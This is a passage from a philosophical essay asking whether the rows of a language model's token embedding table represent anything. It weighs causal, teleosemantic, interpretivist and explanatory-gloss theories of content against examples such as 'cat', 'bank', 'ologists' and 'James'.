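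Fodor also doubted that learning ends at a definite point. This objection is weaker for language models than for animals, because developers stop changing a model's weights at a particular time. But the main difficulty is worse for language models, because training also uses the row for *cat* in texts about jazz musicians and Unix, and adjusts it to improve the predictions there. Nobody treats these uses as mistakes. A learning period would therefore give the row a content like *cat, jazz musician or command*. A teacher who intended the row to mean the animal could exclude the other two, but a theory that relies on the teacher's intentions presupposes content instead of explaining it. In any case, nobody who trains a language model has an intention for each row.

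An account of representation must also specify which link in the causal chain a state represents. A dog reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern triggers a brain state, so the state carries information about all three. Landau and Keren ask why the dog should determine the content rather than the light or the pattern. The chain that leads to a token's row is longer. A cat does something, a person notices it, the person types *cat*, a tokenizer converts the letters into an ID, and the model fetches the row.

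One early proposal was to count only what causes a state under normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. This would exclude the fox but not the pattern on the retina, which also occurs in good light. For the same reason, it would not exclude the string *cat*.

Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. Foxes trigger the state only because dogs do, since a fox has to be mistaken for a dog. If dogs stopped triggering the state, foxes would stop too, but dogs could go on triggering it even if foxes stopped. The state therefore means *dog*. The theory handles some mistaken uses of *cat* equally well. People who type *cat* after glimpsing a young fox do so only because they use *cat* for cats.

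Applied to the whole chain, however, the theory implies that the row represents the string. If English speakers adopted a new word for cats, cats would no longer cause models to fetch this row, but the string *cat* still would. If the string stopped leading to the row, cats would stop too. The link from cats to the row therefore depends on the link from the string, but not vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection for perception, using the example of a dog that can affect the brain through only one pattern on the retina. It calls this assumption unrealistic. Real dogs can be seen from many angles, and heard. For a token's row, the assumption is exactly true, because things in the world can lead to the row for *cat* only through that token.

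### Content from function

Function could determine which of its causes a state represents, just as a fuel gauge's purpose may determine that its needle represents volume rather than range. Teleosemantic theories apply this idea to minds. They hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. Ruth Millikan, who developed the best-known version, derives functions from a history of selection and emphasises a state's consumers, the systems that use it to guide what they do.

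Some rabbits might have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs would catch fewer of these rabbits, so the wiring would spread through the population. If it spread because the neurons respond to dogs, responding to dogs is their function, and firing in response to a stuffed dog is an error.

Fodor objected that one could equally say the neurons spread because they respond to things that look like dogs. Defenders reply that only real dogs eat rabbits, so dogs explain why the rabbits with these neurons did better. This reply gives a reason to think the neurons represent a cause in the world rather than its effects on the senses, but it doesn't settle which cause. If being eaten is what matters, perhaps the neurons represent predators of a certain kind rather than dogs.

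Donald Davidson's Swampman is the standard objection to theories that base content on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a human being. The copy walks and talks like the original, but nothing in it has been selected for anything, so a strictly historical theory implies that none of its states has content. Many people find this hard to believe.

Landau and Keren report that Nicholas Shea, in his 2018 theory, accepts that a new Swampman's states have no settled contents. But he holds that they can acquire contents once Swampman interacts with its surroundings and feedback stabilises what works, because learning, like evolution, can supply functions. This matters for language models, which are trained but did not evolve.

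One can imagine a swamp model too. Suppose that the random numbers with which training begins happened to equal the finished weights of a trained model. The two models would give the same answers to every prompt, but training would have shaped the rows of only one of them. On Shea's view the other could acquire contents through learning. A model that people use without changing its weights learns nothing that lasts beyond a conversation, however, so its rows might remain without content indefinitely. Anyone who finds this absurd should look for an account that depends on what the rows do now. (Ordinary copying raises no such problem, since a copied file has its numbers because training produced them in the original.)

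### The function that training gives a row

Training adjusts every row to reduce prediction error, so all rows have the same general function. The row for *cat* has its particular numbers because, together with the rest of the network, they improved predictions in texts where *cat* occurred. To determine what that row in particular represents, we also have to identify which information made those numbers helpful.

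Some of the information in a vector is plainly about language, for instance that *is* can follow *the cat* but *are* usually cannot. Other information could be about language or the world. A model that expects *purred* after *the cat* does well because cats purr, and also because people write that they do. In the rabbit case, defenders could point out that only real dogs do harm. In text prediction, however, the likeliest next word counts as a success even when it is false. If Poland changed its capital and few people knew, "Warsaw" would still be the likeliest word after "The capital of Poland is". The facts matter only because they influence what people write. The function that prediction alone gives a row therefore most naturally concerns how its token is used.

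Information in a token's embedding can have the function of representing something only where training has shaped that embedding. A glitch token's embedding has hardly any such function. Rare words are an intermediate case because training has only partly shaped their embeddings, and what remains of their random starting values was never selected for anything.

Whether a row has content also depends on whether the function must belong to the row itself or could belong to the network that reads it. In Bochkov's experiments, models learned to use codes that stayed fixed during training. These codes would have no content under a theory that requires selection to have shaped the vector itself. They could have content under a theory like Millikan's, which emphasises the systems that use a representation, because training shaped how the network responds to each code. The code for *cat* would then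 be like the English word, whose letters are also arbitrary.

### Harding's three conditions

Jacqueline Harding turned these philosophical requirements into something that researchers can test. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, considers a model that performs some task, such as judging whether sentences are grammatical. She divides the model into an upstream part, which converts an input s into a vector h(s), and a downstream part, which converts that vector into an answer. The vectors for all the inputs in the task form a pattern. This pattern represents a property Z of the inputs if

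- it carries information about Z;
- the model uses this information to perform the task;
- a vector h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent whether s has Z.

Harding takes these conditions to be building blocks that most theories of representation share, including Shea's and theories based on conceptual role. She doesn't offer them as a new theory or as strictly necessary and sufficient. She proposes tests that use probes to find the information and interventions to remove or change it.

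To apply this to an embedding table, we can treat the tokenizer and the lookup as the upstream part and all the layers above as the downstream part. The first condition is easy to meet, because probing and clustering have shown that trained rows carry accessible information about grammar, pleasantness and much else.

The second condition is more demanding. Baker and colleagues distinguish information that would be useful, information in a usable format, and information that a system really uses. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily decoded form even though the texture doesn't help the rat find the food. Similarly, many properties that probes find in an embedding table could be easy to decode but of no help to the model. The best evidence of use is that shifting the row for *winter* changed Gemma's answers about winter, but such evidence covers only a few properties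 and models. It also falls slightly short of what Harding requires, because a model may respond to a change in a vector without normally relying on the corresponding information. To show that a model relies on information about pleasantness, one would have to remove that information from the rows, leave everything else unchanged, and find that the model predicts ordinary text less well.

### How a row could be wrong

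The third condition is hard to meet if a row represents only which token has occurred, because the model fetches the row for *cat* whenever *cat* occurs. A memory fault could still make the model fetch the wrong row. That is perhaps enough for error "in principle", but the content would be very thin.

A row can misrepresent other properties. According to Harding, a vector misrepresents a property if, when used in the normal way, it makes the downstream part of the model process the input as though the input had a property that it lacks. The model then usually does its task less well.

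Suppose the row for *terrific* lies among the rows for unpleasant words, next to *terrible* and *horrible*. Given "The food was terrific, so we", the model predicts *left* or *complained*. Researchers work out a direction for pleasantness from other words and move the row for *terrific* along it. If the predictions improve, and moving the row in random directions doesn't help, the researchers have a good case that the original row misrepresented *terrific* as unpleasant.

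If the network reads pleasantness correctly from thousands of other rows along the same direction, the simplest explanation is that this one row is in the wrong place, not that the network misread it. This holds even though changing the network could also have corrected the predictions. If the network misread all the rows, as it would if only the table were rotated, it would be more reasonable to say that the rows and the network no longer match.

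Glitch tokens are poor examples of misrepresentation because the network has no normal way of using their rows. A rare word with a partly trained row would be a better candidate.

A row could also become wrong because the world changes. Before 2020, *corona* mostly referred to a beer or the outer part of the Sun's atmosphere. A model trained on text from then would be poorly suited to later news. Harding calls such an environment uncooperative and notes that theorists disagree about whether it produces misrepresentation. Some hold that a state hasn't gone wrong if it works exactly as it was selected to.

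Harding imagines a model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it misclassifies the ambiguous word *waltzes* as a verb. Suppose the row for *waltzes*, which is the same for the noun and the verb, pushes the model towards the verb. If the row represents this occurrence of *waltzes* as a verb, it is wrong. If it represents *waltzes* as a word that is more often a verb than a noun, it may be right, just as a forecast of a 70% chance of rain may be right even if the day stays dry. The error then lies in the later layers, which fail to use the context. The second reading fits the row better because the row is the same for every occurrence. Finding errors in a row therefore requires evidence about many occurrences of its token.

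*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's definition makes every claim about what a model represents relative to a task, which makes such claims less general. It also denies that accuracy and success go together, because two algorithms can use the same representation, one to succeed reliably and the other to fail reliably. For example, a network could read pleasantness correctly from the rows and then always choose the opposite of the fitting word. In the test for *terrific*, moving the row to the right place would make such a network's predictions worse. An improvement in performance therefore isn't enough by itself, and the test also needs to check how the network uses the other rows.

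### The vector grounding problem

The possible errors discussed so far have been about words. Whether a row could also be wrong about cats is an instance of the problem described in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023). It derives from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem of 1990. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of symbols leads only to more strings, and nothing connects any of them to the world. A language model computes with vectors instead of symbols, but its vectors also seem to lead only to more vectors. If people have to supply the connection to the world, the vectors have no meaning of their own.

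Writers on this topic use "grounding" for at least five different relations, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it is about | a map of Paris and the city |
| Sensorimotor | a word and experiences of seeing, hearing or moving | *football* and what it is like to kick a ball |
| Relational | a word and other words | *bachelor* and *unmarried* |
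| Communicative | what two speakers take each other to mean | asking someone to rephrase a remark |
| Epistemic | a word and a store of facts | a medical program that looks up symptoms in its database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. This includes the connection to sensory experience, which many people expect to solve it. They imagine an implant that records everything a person perceives and does. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings would have links between words, sights and movements that no text could provide. But it would still be predicting recordings made by other beings, just as a language model predicts text.

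The abstract of the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) draws two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. A state must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to things in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

They think language models can meet the first condition through human writing, which is shaped by the world it describes. This connection to the world is indirect, but people are also connected only indirectly to many of the things they think about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are about uranium.

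Meeting the second condition is harder, since predicting the next token is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this proximate function from ultimate functions, which a model performs by predicting tokens. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which people rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and the model learns to produce answers they would rank highly. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so this training gives the model the function of producing true statements, and internal states that lead to a false statement misrepresent the world.

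More tentatively, they suggest that examples in a prompt can set a task with a standard of accuracy, and that prediction alone may be enough in small, rule-governed domains. A model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello developed internal states that track the board position, because this helps to predict legal moves. Surprisingly, some models that receive images don't qualify on this account. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, links words to images, but nothing in its training obviously gives it the function of representing the world accurately.

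### Facts or people's beliefs

Critics have mostly attacked the second condition. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accepts that a causal link to things through other people's language is no different in kind from many of our own links, but doubts that training gives models functions directed at particular things in the world. Williams treats the models' limitation to text as the main challenge to the view that they represent more than language.

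*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* develops the objection from within teleosemantics. It argues that the vectors of a model trained only on prediction represent statistics about which words occur together. Further training on human feedback, it argues, makes the vectors represent what people believe, as expressed in their texts and ratings, rather than the world.

The objection is strong because it uses the same reasoning that favoured dogs over things that look like dogs. If most raters believe that bats are blind, they will rank an answer with this mistake above a correct one. The model's reward depends on the raters' judgement, so the truth matters only when it influences that judgement. Facts about bats that the raters don't know have no effect on the model, whereas real dogs eat rabbits whether or not anyone recognises them as dogs.

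Defenders can reply that the same argument would give the wrong result for children. Adults correct children's use of many words according to what the adults believe, but we don't conclude that a child's word *fox* stands for whatever adults believe to be a fox. Raters may also look up the answers, and developers ask them to reward truth rather than agreement. The comparison with children is imperfect, though, because a child also meets animals that behave in ways no adult predicted, and a model needs some similar source of correction. Training that scores a computer program by running it provides one, since the program works or fails regardless of anyone's opinion. That could ground representations of what programs do, but it would do little to ground representations of cats.

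In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the states that persist through further training do so because they carry information that matters for true answers. This explanation is hard to apply to a row of the embedding table, because some methods of further training leave the table unchanged and others adjust only the rows for tokens that occur in the new examples. The row for *cat* may persist because it helps the model give true answers about cats, or just because this stage of training didn't test it. Only persistence for the first reason would count as selection. Even if some of the model's internal states refer to things in the world, we would need a separate argument to show that the row for *cat* does.

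Some doubt that any such argument could succeed. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves allow that the best theory of content for artificial networks may differ from the theories philosophers developed for animals, and that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts at all.

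### A row before anyone looks it up

Most of these authors don't look for content in stored weights. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes that activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, refer to things and have truth conditions. Harding also treats patterns of activations as the vehicles of content. A row of the embedding table consists of stored weights, and the row for the token *cat* has no effect while the model processes a text without that token.

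But the distinction is less sharp for these rows than for other weights. An ordinary weight multiplies its input and never becomes an activation itself. When *cat* occurs, the model copies its row, and in many models this copy is the first activation at that position. The copy and the stored row contain the same numbers, so if only the copy has content, something other than the numbers must explain the difference.

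A stored embedding row and the copy a model uses when processing a text contain the same numbers, but they can differ in what they represent because the model uses them differently. A signal flag in a locker has a meaning under the fleet's code, but a sailor reports something with it only by hoisting it. Similarly, a stored row could have a standing meaning without representing anything about a particular text. Only the copy could represent, correctly or incorrectly, something about that text, such as that a sentence in it mentions an animal.

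If a row's function is to supply the network with what its token's uses have in common, the row could misrepresent facts about the token in general even when the network is not looking it up. Similarly, a dictionary that defines *terrific* as "very bad" is wrong even when nobody is reading it, because people wrote it to be consulted. The earlier test for misrepresentation supports this reading, since it compared the row for *terrific* with how people use the word in general, not with any single sentence.

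Theories of content disagree about how much of a model must still exist for its embeddings to have content. If someone saved the embedding table in a file and deleted the network trained with it, the rows would keep their functions on a strictly historical theory, just as a heart in a jar still has the function of pumping blood. On a theory that requires present use, the rows would lose their content, though a researcher could still learn a good deal about English from the numbers.

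## Which content a token's vector would have, and whether opacity counts against it

If a token's embedding represents something, it could represent the token as a string of characters, how the token is used, a word meaning that the surrounding text then narrows, or the thing the word refers to. All four seem possible for *cat*, but other tokens are less straightforward. *Bank* has two unrelated meanings. The word ending *ologists*, which some tokenizers store as a single token, completes words such as *biologists* and *geologists* but isn't a word itself. *James* is a name that millions of people share.

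### The string and its pattern of use

The string works equally well as the content of all three tokens' vectors, because the model fetches each row whenever its string occurs. But this would also be true of random rows, so treating the string as the content leaves out everything that training adds. At most, the row for *bank* stands for the string as a catalogue number stands for a book, without fully describing it.

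A token's pattern of use covers which tokens tend to occur around it, and how often. *Ologists* follows *bi* and *ge*, and plural verbs tend to come after it. *James* often follows *King* or precedes a surname, and later sentences tend to use *he*. *Bank* occurs mostly in texts about money and sometimes in texts about rivers. A token can have such a pattern whether it has one meaning, several or none, so this content also fits all three tokens. It is also the content that training rewards most directly.

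It is less clear whose use of a word its row would represent. If a model learns mostly from financial news, its row for *bank* will strongly favor the financial sense, which is accurate for the training text but misleading about English. Training fits the row to the training text, but developers want good predictions on new text. We can't judge whether the row is wrong without a theory of content that specifies which of these standards applies.

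One could also doubt that a pattern of use is a meaning. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, separates inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between text and the world. The inference from "she bought a car" to "she bought a vehicle" belongs to inferential semantics. Søgaard doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between inferential semantics and syntax, because a model that has learned to distinguish verbs from nouns may look very much like one that has learned to distinguish processes from things. For example, the information that a plural verb can follow *ologists* is hard to separate from the information that *ologists* concerns more than one person.

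### A standing meaning that context modifies

In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2026) derives a theory of meaning from how transformers work. He assumes that a language model interprets the sentences it receives and that its contextual embeddings hold the interpretation, though sceptics can treat the language model as a scientific model of a system that interprets. On his theory, a token embedding is the word's standing meaning, which is the same on every occasion, and the attention heads modify it to suit the text.

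The theory bears on a dispute about how much context contributes to what people say. Suppose someone paints a plant's brown leaves green. "The leaves are green" may be true when a decorator says it and false when a botanist does. Radical contextualists hold that a word's stored meaning is never the right kind of thing to form part of what a speaker says, while semantic minimalists hold that it can be. Grindrod places transformers between the two views. Attention heads change practically every vector, as a contextualist would expect, but the stored vectors have the same number of dimensions as the contextual ones and seem to carry the same kind of information.

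He cites several findings in support. In BERT's embedding table, the nearest neighbours of *horse* include *horses*, *dog*, *cattle* and *bike*. Suganami and Shinnou used word2vec vectors as a transformer's token embeddings, and the model sorted documents with no loss of accuracy. Takahashi and colleagues used token embeddings to help detect idioms. They expected the contextual embedding of *bucket* to be further from its token embedding in "kick the bucket" than in a sentence about mopping a floor. This work is the most relevant because they treat the token embedding as a standard meaning from which particular uses depart.

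The argument from equal dimensions is weaker, because two vectors of the same size can encode quite different things. For example, a model that predicts the next token uses the final vector at the position of *bank* to score candidates for the token after *bank*. Grindrod also argues that if token embeddings were merely profiles of use, the contextual embeddings computed from them would lack meaning too. The models that Bochkov trained on binary codes are a counterexample, because whatever meaning their contextual embeddings had must have come from the layers above.

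Words with several meanings raise a further problem. Linguists distinguish homonymy, in which unrelated meanings happen to share a form, from polysemy, in which one word has several related senses. *Bank* is a homonym. *Book* is polysemous, since a book that falls on someone's toe is an object, while an author's best book is a text. On one account of polysemy, speakers store a single core meaning for *book* and modify it as needed. The core could be

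- too thin to use by itself, so that context has to add something;
- too rich, so that context has to select from it;
- one of the usable senses, which context sometimes changes.

A rival account gives the word a region in a continuous space, where every point is a possible sense, and stores no core. According to Grindrod, transformers combine the two accounts, because the token embedding acts as a core and the contextual embeddings spread over a region. He leaves open whether the core is too thin or too rich. That distinction may not apply clearly to vectors, since it is hard to say when two vectors contain the same piece of information.

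The senses of *book* plausibly share a core meaning, but the two meanings of *bank*, a financial institution and the edge of a river, have hardly anything in common. A transformer still stores one row for each word. In BERT, the closest neighbours of *rock* include *stone* (with a similarity of 0.46), *metal* (0.38), *pop* (0.37), *boulder* (0.34) and *punk* (0.34), a mixture of geology and music. Grindrod finds this counterintuitive. Critics of theories that simply list a word's senses complain that they treat polysemy like homonymy. Transformers seem to make the opposite mistake, treating unrelated meanings as if they were related senses of one word.

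The case for a standing meaning is stronger for *ologists*, even though it isn't a word. It means roughly "people who study", and the token before it narrows this to people who study living things or the Earth. If a tokenizer splits *apologists* into *ap* and *ologists*, the network has to override that meaning. Many other fragments, such as "ee", have no such meaning. The standing meaning of *James* would be little more than "a person called James", and context would have to determine which person.

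### The thing the word refers to

Reference is most plausible for names. Søgaard compares five positions on the semantics of language models:

- they have only syntax;
- they have inferential but not referential semantics;
- they also refer, because their internal structure matches other representations of the world;
- they also refer, because they belong to chains of communication that lead back to things;
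- only chatbots refer, because people have given them feedback.

He defends a sixth position, that structure and chains both contribute to reference in chatbots and other language models. Structure is the more natural explanation for colour words, and chains for proper names. A man is called James because someone gave him the name and others picked it up, whether or not he fits any description. People who later write about him extend the chain, and a model trained on their texts may join it.

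But each chain passes through particular uses of a name, and the model fetches the same row for every use. It fetches the row for *James* whether a text is about the novelist Henry James or the basketball player LeBron James, so the row by itself refers to neither. The row for *Tillerson*, from RoBERTa's cluster of political names, is a better candidate for referring to one person because most texts that contain the name are about the same former US secretary of state.

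In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) argues that an expression has referential profiles, which are organised sets of descriptions, inferences, contrasts and corrections that people use to keep track of something. For *Paris*, a question about the Louvre calls for a different profile from a remark about Paris, Texas. On this view, a model must be able to use the context to activate the right profile, but the token doesn't need a permanent tie to one city. Rhee therefore criticises "referential atomism", the tendency to treat reference as a link between one expression and one thing. Rhee also argues that if models refer at all, they do so derivatively, through the traces that people's dealings with the world have left in language.

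This suggests that reference belongs to a token in its context and the row only provides material from which the network builds a profile. It also makes reference similar to use, since a profile consists largely of uses, contrasts and continuations. The difference is that people developed those uses while dealing with a real city, and a theory of reference has to explain why that history matters to what the row represents.

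Causal history alone would make reference too easy. Søgaard objects that if a causal connection to people's texts were enough, even a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would understand language. The same problem arises for individual embedding rows. The glitch token *petertodd* looks like somebody's username, so a causal chain may connect its row to that person, even though the network never learned to respond to the token.

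If only chatbots can refer, one of two identical models could refer while the other doesn't, which Søgaard considers absurd. This would happen if a model already worked so well in conversation that further training changed none of its numbers. The case is realistic for an embedding table, because some methods of further training leave the table unchanged.

A referent also can't be the whole content of a row. *Burma* and *Myanmar* name the same country, but writers use them in different periods and political settings, so training gives them different vectors. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference from its sense, the way it presents what it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. Schüle argues that a language model's vector space resembles Fregean sense, partly because a word can have a sense without referring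 to anything, as *Odysseus* does. The comparison suits *Burma* better than *James*, because many philosophers take a sense to be a way of determining a referent, and the row for *James* doesn't determine one.

### Rich or indeterminate

| Possible content | *bank* | *ologists* | *James* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The string | identified, not described | identified, not described | identified, not described |
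| The pattern of use | mostly money, sometimes rivers | follows *bi* or *ge*, takes plural verbs | follows *King*, precedes surnames |
| A standing meaning | no common core | "people who study" | "a person called James" |
| The thing referred to | none until context selects a sense | none by itself | no particular person |

Only the pattern of use both fits every token and explains what training does to the rows. A standing meaning suits *ologists* and ordinary words such as *horse*, and a referent is most plausible for names with one well-known bearer. A row could also have several of these contents at once without being indeterminate, just as a train ticket gives a determinate date, seat and price. The row for *ologists* could represent, along different directions, that the token is plural, that it concerns people and that it is common in scientific prose.

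Mixing can cause real indeterminacy if the vector has too few dimensions. Suppose a table has only two, one for money and one for water. *Bank* concerns money in 70% of its uses and water in the other 30%, so its vector is (0.7, 0.3). *Wharf* always concerns both trade and water, and its vector is also (0.7, 0.3). These numbers don't settle whether a token alternates between two subjects or always combines them, and the network can't treat the two tokens differently. A third dimension that marks ambiguity would separate the two tokens, with (0.7, 0.3, 1) for *bank* and (0.7, 0.3, 0) for *wharf*, and would make the vector for *bank* both richer and more determinate.

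Real vectors may contain something like this third number. Grindrod describes an experiment in which Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a word's vector whether the word is ambiguous, and the probe was highly accurate. They used static vectors like word2vec's, so the token embeddings of transformers still need testing.

Adding dimensions doesn't help separate contents that nearly always go together, such as how people use *terrific* and how good the things it describes are.

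### The argument from opacity

A more direct argument for indeterminacy starts from the fact that nobody can translate an embedding into a statement of what it represents:

1. Nobody can interpret the vector for *bank*.
2. If nobody can interpret something, it has no determinate content.
3. Therefore the vector for *bank* has no determinate content.

The first premise is true of the individual numbers in a vector, but less clearly true of the whole vector, since researchers can learn a good deal about it from probes and neighbouring vectors. The main problem is that the second premise confuses unknown content with absent content. Until 1952 nobody could read Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Greece. When Michael Ventris deciphered it, scholars discovered that many of the tablets were inventories. If illegible signs had no determinate content, the tablets would have had none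 until Ventris deciphered them.

The analogy has limits. Scribes wrote Linear B for readers who knew the script, and their shared conventions gave the signs meaning. Nobody wrote the embedding table for a reader, and only the network has been trained to respond to its rows. An undeciphered sign may also turn out to mean nothing, so our inability to read something leaves open whether it has content. Scholars still disagree, for example, about whether the signs of the ancient Indus civilisation are writing at all.

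The available evidence is different too. Linear A, a related script that nobody has deciphered, survives in a small number of mostly short inscriptions, whereas researchers who study an open language model have all of its numbers and can repeat any experiment. If several contents still fitted a vector equally well after every possible experiment, ignorance would be a poor explanation. The arguments for the inscrutability of reference imply that several contents would still fit. But those arguments depend on rival interpretations fitting equally well, not on how hard the vector is to read.

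Schüle writes that a single vector is "just a bunch of numbers" and becomes meaningful only in relation to other points. This claim is about what gives the vector its content, whereas the argument from opacity is about whether people can discover that content. A Linear B sign would also mean nothing without the rest of the script and its users, but it could have a definite meaning as part of the script.

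### Content as the best interpretation

Some theories make interpretability part of what it is to have content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces this approach to the 1970s, when David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson's interpreter had to do this from behaviour alone, and Daniel Dennett's later "intentional stance" also relied only on behaviour. Chalmers proposes a version for AI in which the interpreter knows a system's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. According to interpretivism, a system has the beliefs that the best interpretation attributes to it, and has none if no interpretation fits.

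The best interpretation of a model may be one that nobody has found, so researchers' present difficulty in interpreting it doesn't show that it lacks content. A system could even have contents that human languages can't express. Chalmers allows for this and suggests that recording such contents might require new notation.

Interpretivism is less favourable to single vectors because it assigns content by interpreting a whole system with beliefs and goals. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The row for *kill* is the same in both cases. On this view, a row can have content only through its contribution to a successful interpretation of the whole model.

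Several accounts of that contribution may work equally well. On one interpretation, the row for *bank* means the financial institution, and the network replaces this meaning when words such as *fishing* are nearby. On another, the row means both things, and the network removes whichever doesn't fit. Both interpretations attribute the same beliefs to the model and predict the same answers, so Davidson's interpreter could not choose between them. An interpreter who can examine the weights could test whether the row itself supplies information about rivers, though even then both descriptions might fit the computation. A model could therefore have fairly determinate beliefs without its individual rows having determinate content.

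A model's answers can change considerably while a token's embedding stays the same. In a study that Chalmers discusses, Meng and colleagues altered a middle layer of GPT-J so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they left the embedding for *Paris* unchanged. The altered model also advised travellers to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", so even the best interpretation of its new belief would be patchy.

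### Content as an explanatory gloss

Egan argues in *How to Think about Mental Content* that the content of an internal state depends partly on what people want to explain. She divides the explanation of a mechanism into two parts. The theory proper describes the mathematical function the mechanism computes and general facts about its surroundings. An "intentional gloss" then assigns ordinary contents to the mechanism's states, which shows how the mathematics explains an ability such as seeing.

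Her example comes from David Marr's theory of vision, in which one mechanism smooths an image and calculates how the light intensity changes across it. The same calculation could be part of a system for hearing, but theorists of vision describe later states of the process as representing edges because this helps explain how an animal sees the objects around it.

Egan then imagines a planet where light behaves differently. An identical mechanism there responds to shadows instead of edges and still helps the local creatures see. A textbook for both planets could describe the mechanism as representing "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. Readers on Earth would find this textbook hard to use. *Edge* suits their questions better, but nothing in nature makes it the correct content and *edgedow* the wrong one.

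On Egan's account, a token embedding's row has a mathematical content that is completely determinate but includes nothing about words. The row is an input to the next layer's calculations, and anyone can write it down. Any further content belongs to the gloss. A researcher explaining how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects may treat the row for *ologists* as representing plurality. Another, explaining why the model goes on to mention universities, may treat it as representing scholars. The row for *cat* could represent the word in an explanation of how the model predicts text, and the animal in an explanation of how it answers questions about pets. Egan sees no reason to look for a single correct content behind these descriptions.

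Opacity matters on this view because a content that nobody understands can't serve as a gloss. People still can't choose whatever gloss they like, because Egan requires the mechanism to use the state in a way that helps with the task. She also allows for error relative to that task. If the row for *terrific* lay among the unpleasant words, it would misrepresent the word relative to the task of predicting restaurant reviews.

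Teleosemantic theories reject Egan's view that content depends on an explainer's interests, since they hold that a state's history can make one content correct whatever anyone wants to explain. Another worry is that the contents of people's own thoughts would then depend on an explainer's interests too. Egan replies that a theory of the mind is supposed to explain how thoughts have meaning, and would make no progress if it attributed meaning to the mind's parts without explaining it. Her view is easier to accept for an embedding than for a thought, because an embedding is a row of a table, with no beliefs that a gloss could misdescribe.

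### Content below the level of words

Researchers usually express a gloss in everyday terms such as *plural* or *scholar*. Paul Smolensky argued in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) that an everyday concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units in a neural network, and that each unit may have a finer content, which he called subconceptual.

Smolensky illustrated the idea with coffee. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves features such as a brown liquid in contact with porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee gives a different result, since the can contains no liquid. The results may resemble one another, but none is a context-independent concept of coffee.

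Unlike these patterns, a static embedding is the same in every context. Because an embedding table can be rotated freely, its columns can't have fixed subconceptual contents, so directions are better candidates. One direction might combine formality, abstractness and a tendency to appear at the ends of sentences in a way that no English word describes. Hewitt and colleagues found machine-only synonyms, such as *lack* for short answers, which suggest that models do respond to features like this.

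The argument from opacity also fails if a direction has a regular effect that no everyday concept captures, because the direction might have a content that people can't state. Interpretivists can agree, as long as they don't limit the best interpretation to English. Chalmers mentions a mouse's map-like representation of places, whose content one could specify as a spatial structure. That content can be true or false without having the form of a sentence. Egan's approach would probably leave the unnamed feature in the mathematical theory, since a gloss that needs a long explanation has little use.

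Content can be determinate without a sentence that states it, as with a dot that marks a well on a map. "The well is north of the church" leaves out most of what the dot represents, and "about two kilometres north" is still less exact than the dot. The dot is wrong if the well is somewhere else. A dot one millimetre wide on a 1:50,000 map covers 50 metres of ground, so its content isn't infinitely precise, but it rules out every place beyond those 50 metres. Coordinates could express the same content, though only for readers who already know how the numbers correspond to places.

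The dot on the map gets its content partly from a rule that links positions on the paper to positions on the ground. An embedding would need such a rule too. The scales that Kozlowski and colleagues found in Gemma, such as beautiful–ugly, come closest to one. A position on that scale could represent a degree of beauty that English has no adjective for. The smallest difference that affects the network would set the precision of this content, as the width of the dot does on the map. But the scales matched people's ratings only moderately, so the rule is at best approximate. Most directions have no known rule. If a direction has no rule at all, no new notation could state what positions along it represent.
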